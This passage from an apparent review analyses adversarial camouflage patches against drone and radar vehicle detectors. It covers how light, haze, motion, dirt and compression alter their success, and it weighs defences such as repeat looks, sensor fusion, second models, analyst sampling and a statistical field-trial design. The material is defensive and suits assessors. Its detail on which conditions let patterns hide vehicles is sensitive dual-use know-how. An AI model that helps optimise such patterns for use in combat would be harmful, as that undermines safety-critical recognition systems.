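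The photographs show one small car at 20 to 50 cm, equivalent to about 5 to 12 m at full size. The results describe the light only as "strong" or "low", with no measured levels. Outdoors, sun and shade made only a modest difference to the street roof patches of Du and colleagues. The simulated decal's success ranged from 10.8% in the evening to 17.4% in the morning, a much smaller variation than with height. Light therefore matters far more for some patterns than for others, and a paper's headline rate does not show which kind it tested.

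### Haze, motion and dirt

Haze scatters light into the line of sight and reduces contrast roughly as $e^{-\beta R}$, where $R$ is the distance and $\beta$ is about 3.9 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 5 km, a pattern keeps 95% of its contrast at 60 m and 46% at 1 km. Field tests from 40 to 122 m therefore provide almost no evidence about the effect of haze at the ranges at which larger aircraft operate.

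Digital tests add weather effects to the image afterwards. When Du and colleagues did this, the reduction in objectness fell from 71% to 62% for the street roof patch, from 81% to 71% for the ground strips and from 88% to 77% for the car park patch. Woo and Lee's roof patch lost about as much effectiveness. Both teams pooled fog with other kinds of weather, so fog's separate effect is unknown.

Bad weather can reduce the measured effect of an attack without helping the defender. In Woo and Lee's test, the weather cut mean average precision (mAP) on unpatched images from 56% to 34%, while mAP on patched images barely changed, from 6% to 7%. The patch caused a smaller share of the misses, but the cars were still hidden from the detector.

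Motion blur depends on how far the target moves across the image while the shutter is open. A car at 15 m/s moves 3 cm in 1/500 of a second. That smears the pattern over three pixels at 1 cm per pixel, but only a tenth of a pixel at 30 cm per pixel, where the image is already too coarse to show the detail that blur would remove. Motion blur therefore matters most in close, sharp imagery. No outdoor test here isolates its effect. Du and colleagues filmed moving cars passing through both sun and shade, so light and movement changed together, and the simulator used by Shrestha and colleagues does not render motion blur.

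Dirt has been studied even less. Hartnett and colleagues report that glare, clouds of dust and trees partly hiding the Jeep changed the patch's recorded colours and also made the Jeep harder to recognise, but they did not separate these effects. In one of their checks, close-up phone photographs of loose printed sheets produced false detections, while a phone photograph of patches fixed to the Jeep produced none on the patches. Either size or light could explain the difference, which hints at how hard such effects are to separate.

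### Camera processing and compression

Before a camera outputs an image, it fills in missing colours, adjusts the white balance, removes noise, sharpens edges and compresses the range of brightness. Different makes do this differently. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks that target individual camera types by exploiting slight differences in their optics and processing. It also notes that researchers had often assumed these processing steps were immune to attack, and had even proposed them as defences. Woo and Lee cite a 2024 study of person detection that found the stability of patches varied widely between cameras.

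An attacker could use this to target one known camera. It also means a patch tuned on one camera's images may fail on another's, so a trial with a consumer drone is a poor substitute for one with the fielded sensor, even at the same ground sample distance.

Most drone video is compressed before it reaches the recogniser. JPEG and many video formats divide the image into small blocks and discard the finest detail in each. At 10 cm per pixel, the roof sheet measures 12 × 8 pixels and falls across two to six of JPEG's 8 × 8 blocks. Many formats also store colour at half the resolution of brightness, which leaves about 6 × 4 colour samples for the sheet. Losing that colour detail could matter a great deal, because Adhikari and colleagues found that colour plays an important part in fooling the detector.

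In the digital radar attacks, compression removed much of the effect of faint pixel changes but almost none of the effect of bending the image. A printed pattern made of broad shapes should behave more like the bent image, though the field tests above don't compare compressed with uncompressed video. An assessor can check this easily by recording raw video once and compressing it at several settings.

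### When another look helps

Suppose an attack hides a vehicle in a share $m$ of looks. If the looks are independent, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for $n$ looks in a row is $m^n$. Over four looks, that chance is 6% for an attack that works half the time and 66% for one that works 90% of the time.

If a miss on one look makes a miss on the next more likely, the benefit shrinks. With a correlation of $\rho$ between two looks,

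$$P(\text{miss both})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

For $m=0.5$ this gives 25% when the looks are independent, 45% when $\rho$ is 0.8 and 50% when the second look repeats the first. Looks are most likely to be correlated when they share the same pattern, model, direction and light, as successive frames from a hovering drone do. For the same reason, a tracker that bridges short gaps gives little protection against a patch that works continuously. If the vehicle carries the patch from the start, the tracker may never establish a track.

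A second look helps most when it changes a condition the attack depends on. The simulated roof decal worked about 30 times as often within 10° of vertical as between 50° and 60°, so a drone that moved to one side would probably find many of the vehicles it had missed from above. Moving closer is less reliable. The decal worked far better at 25 m than at 55 m, so descending would have helped the attacker. But in Yong and colleagues' test of a heat-blocking sheet on a pedestrian, the detector recovered as the person approached.

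More radar satellites can image a target from more directions. Lemeire and colleagues count 48 radar satellites operated by ICEYE and seven by Capella Space in June 2025. A layout that worked from only one direction could be exposed by images taken from others. Layouts designed for every direction would be harder to expose this way, and the same recogniser could fail on several images of the same target.

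### A second sensor, a second model or an analyst

Whether adding a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose a printed patch makes the visible-light detector miss 90% of vehicles, while a thermal detector misses 10% as usual, and their errors are independent. If the system reports a vehicle when either detector finds one, it misses 9%. If it requires both to agree, it misses 91%, even though the attacker has defeated only one of them. However, the first rule passes on the false alarms of both detectors.

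Combining sensors again helps less when they are not independent. Night or thick fog can leave only one sensor working. Long and colleagues' printed boards disturbed visible and thermal images at once, because dark ink also absorbs more sunlight and so heats up. Radar is a better sensor to combine with either camera because ink barely affects its echo, though reflectors or a metal-backed net could still change the radar image.

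A cheaper defence is to run a second model on the same images. In simulation, the pattern that Lou and colleagues optimised on YOLOv3 lowered that detector's average precision (AP) from 0.53 to 0.02. AP fell much less for two larger, more general models, from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP. Those models would have detected many of the cars that YOLOv3 missed. However, an attacker who knew about them could optimise the pattern against them too, and two models trained on the same data might share more weaknesses.

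Human analysts make different mistakes from a network. An analyst looking at a car surrounded by bright printed strips would probably see both, but a vehicle the network misses leaves nothing in the output to prompt a person to look. To catch such misses, analysts could review a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing. If they review 5% of those images and recognise every vehicle they see, they have a 5% chance of catching a single hidden vehicle but a 64% chance of catching at least one of twenty in separate images. Random checks are therefore better at revealing repeated attacks than at finding a particular target. They work less well in darkness, in haze or at 30 cm per pixel, where the analyst and the network may fail for the same reason.

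### Evidence from government programmes and wars

There is apparently no public, confirmed case of an optimised pattern being used in war, and none of the studies described so far reports one. Their field tests used civilian cars, a Jeep and volunteers, and researchers tested the radar attacks only on computers.

Reports from current wars describe many nets, decoys and jamming, but these work differently from adversarial attacks. A net covers the target or blends it into the background for any observer, a decoy offers a false target, and jamming disrupts a signal. The tyres on Russian bombers are closer to an adversarial attack, because a US official linked them to computer vision, but nobody has shown that an optimiser chose where to place them.

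A photograph of a strangely painted vehicle would not prove that someone had used an adversarial pattern, because the paint could be ordinary disruptive camouflage. A recovered pattern would be better evidence if it fooled one or more recognisers much more often than a shuffled version of it did.

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called GARD on defences against deceptive inputs. A later programme, SABER, is meant to build a red team to test battlefield systems that use AI. Such a team could produce the missing measurements, but an armed force would have good reasons to classify them. The nearest public equivalent is the desert trial by Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, where the patches failed because of problems that a better-prepared attacker might avoid.

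The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the attack is rare, because a successful attack would be hard to notice and neither side would gain much by announcing it. Ordinary nets and decoys are available now and require no knowledge of the enemy's model, which is a good reason to expect forces to use them first.

### A trial for an assessor

Someone responsible for a fielded system can measure most of this directly. The trial needs four versions of each target:

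| The vehicle carries | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows how well the system works in those conditions |
| A random pattern of the same size and material, in the same place | Measures the effect of covering part of the vehicle |
| The camouflage that an opponent would normally use | Shows whether optimisation improves on existing methods |
| The optimised pattern | Measures the whole attack |

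The random noise patch that Adhikari and colleagues liken to a camouflage net can't stand in for one, because a real net's colours and texture are chosen to match the ground.

Each version should then appear at several ranges, viewing angles and light levels. Three ranges, three angles and two light levels make 18 conditions, or 72 with the four versions. One pass over each of six vehicles in all 72 takes 432 passes, or 72 hours of flying at ten minutes each. Each version gets 108 passes, with 36 at each range but only six in each combination of range, angle and light. Six passes are enough to reveal a collapse in one condition, but a moderate difference could easily be luck.

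A test needs several kinds of vehicle, because the same pattern can have opposite effects on different ones. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the segmenter often failed to recognise the plain sides and roof of a box truck, and adding almost anything to the roof helped it. A grey square improved the outline in 96% of the box truck images. The optimised decal also improved the outline on average, but by less than the unoptimised one. Three vehicles are too few to estimate how much such effects vary.

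The trial should also include several optimised patterns. When Shrestha and colleagues ran the same optimisation three times from different random starts, success against SegFormer-B0 ranged from 12.7% to 17.2%. The supplier should choose the patterns using images from outside the trial and state what they knew about the recogniser. A white-box pattern tests the worst case, while one made on a surrogate represents a more likely opponent. If the budget allows only one, the white-box pattern is the safer choice because it is more reassuring if that attack fails.

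The assessor should fix the detection threshold, the definition of success and the main comparison before the first flight. The threshold should be the one operators use, and the assessor should report its false-alarm rate. Success could mean, for example, that the system reports no vehicle at any time during a pass. The crew should test the four versions in random order, so that the morning passes don't all go to one version, and whoever scores the output should not know which version the vehicle carried. A panel of stripes of known widths beside the vehicle would show how much detail reached the recogniser on each pass.

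The number of passes depends on the difference worth detecting. For detection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent passes for each version. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Difference in detection rate | One main comparison | Three comparisons, with a stricter test |
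|---|---|---|
| 90% against 50% | 17 passes per version | 23 |
| 90% against 80% | about 200 | about 260 |

The approximation underestimates the number of passes needed when samples are small, and an exact test of the larger difference would need about 25. A small trial can still show whether an attack has a very large effect, but showing that it is slightly better than a camouflage net takes roughly ten times as much flying.

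These numbers count passes, since the frames within a pass mostly repeat one another. Passes over the same vehicle are not fully independent either. If there are 18 passes over each vehicle with a given version and the correlation between them is 0.1, the 108 passes provide about as much information as 40 independent ones. Testing all four versions on every vehicle recovers some of that loss, because a vehicle that is easy to find in every version doesn't bias the comparison between them. Only testing more vehicles can reduce the uncertainty that arises because the attack may work unusually well on some of them.

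To show that a system resists an attack, an assessor needs the upper bound on the attack's success rate already used for the tests on die-cast vehicles, which is $1-0.05^{1/n}$ after the attack fails $n$ times in a row. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 independent passes with no successful attack, and the result covers only the patterns, ranges, angles and light in the trial.
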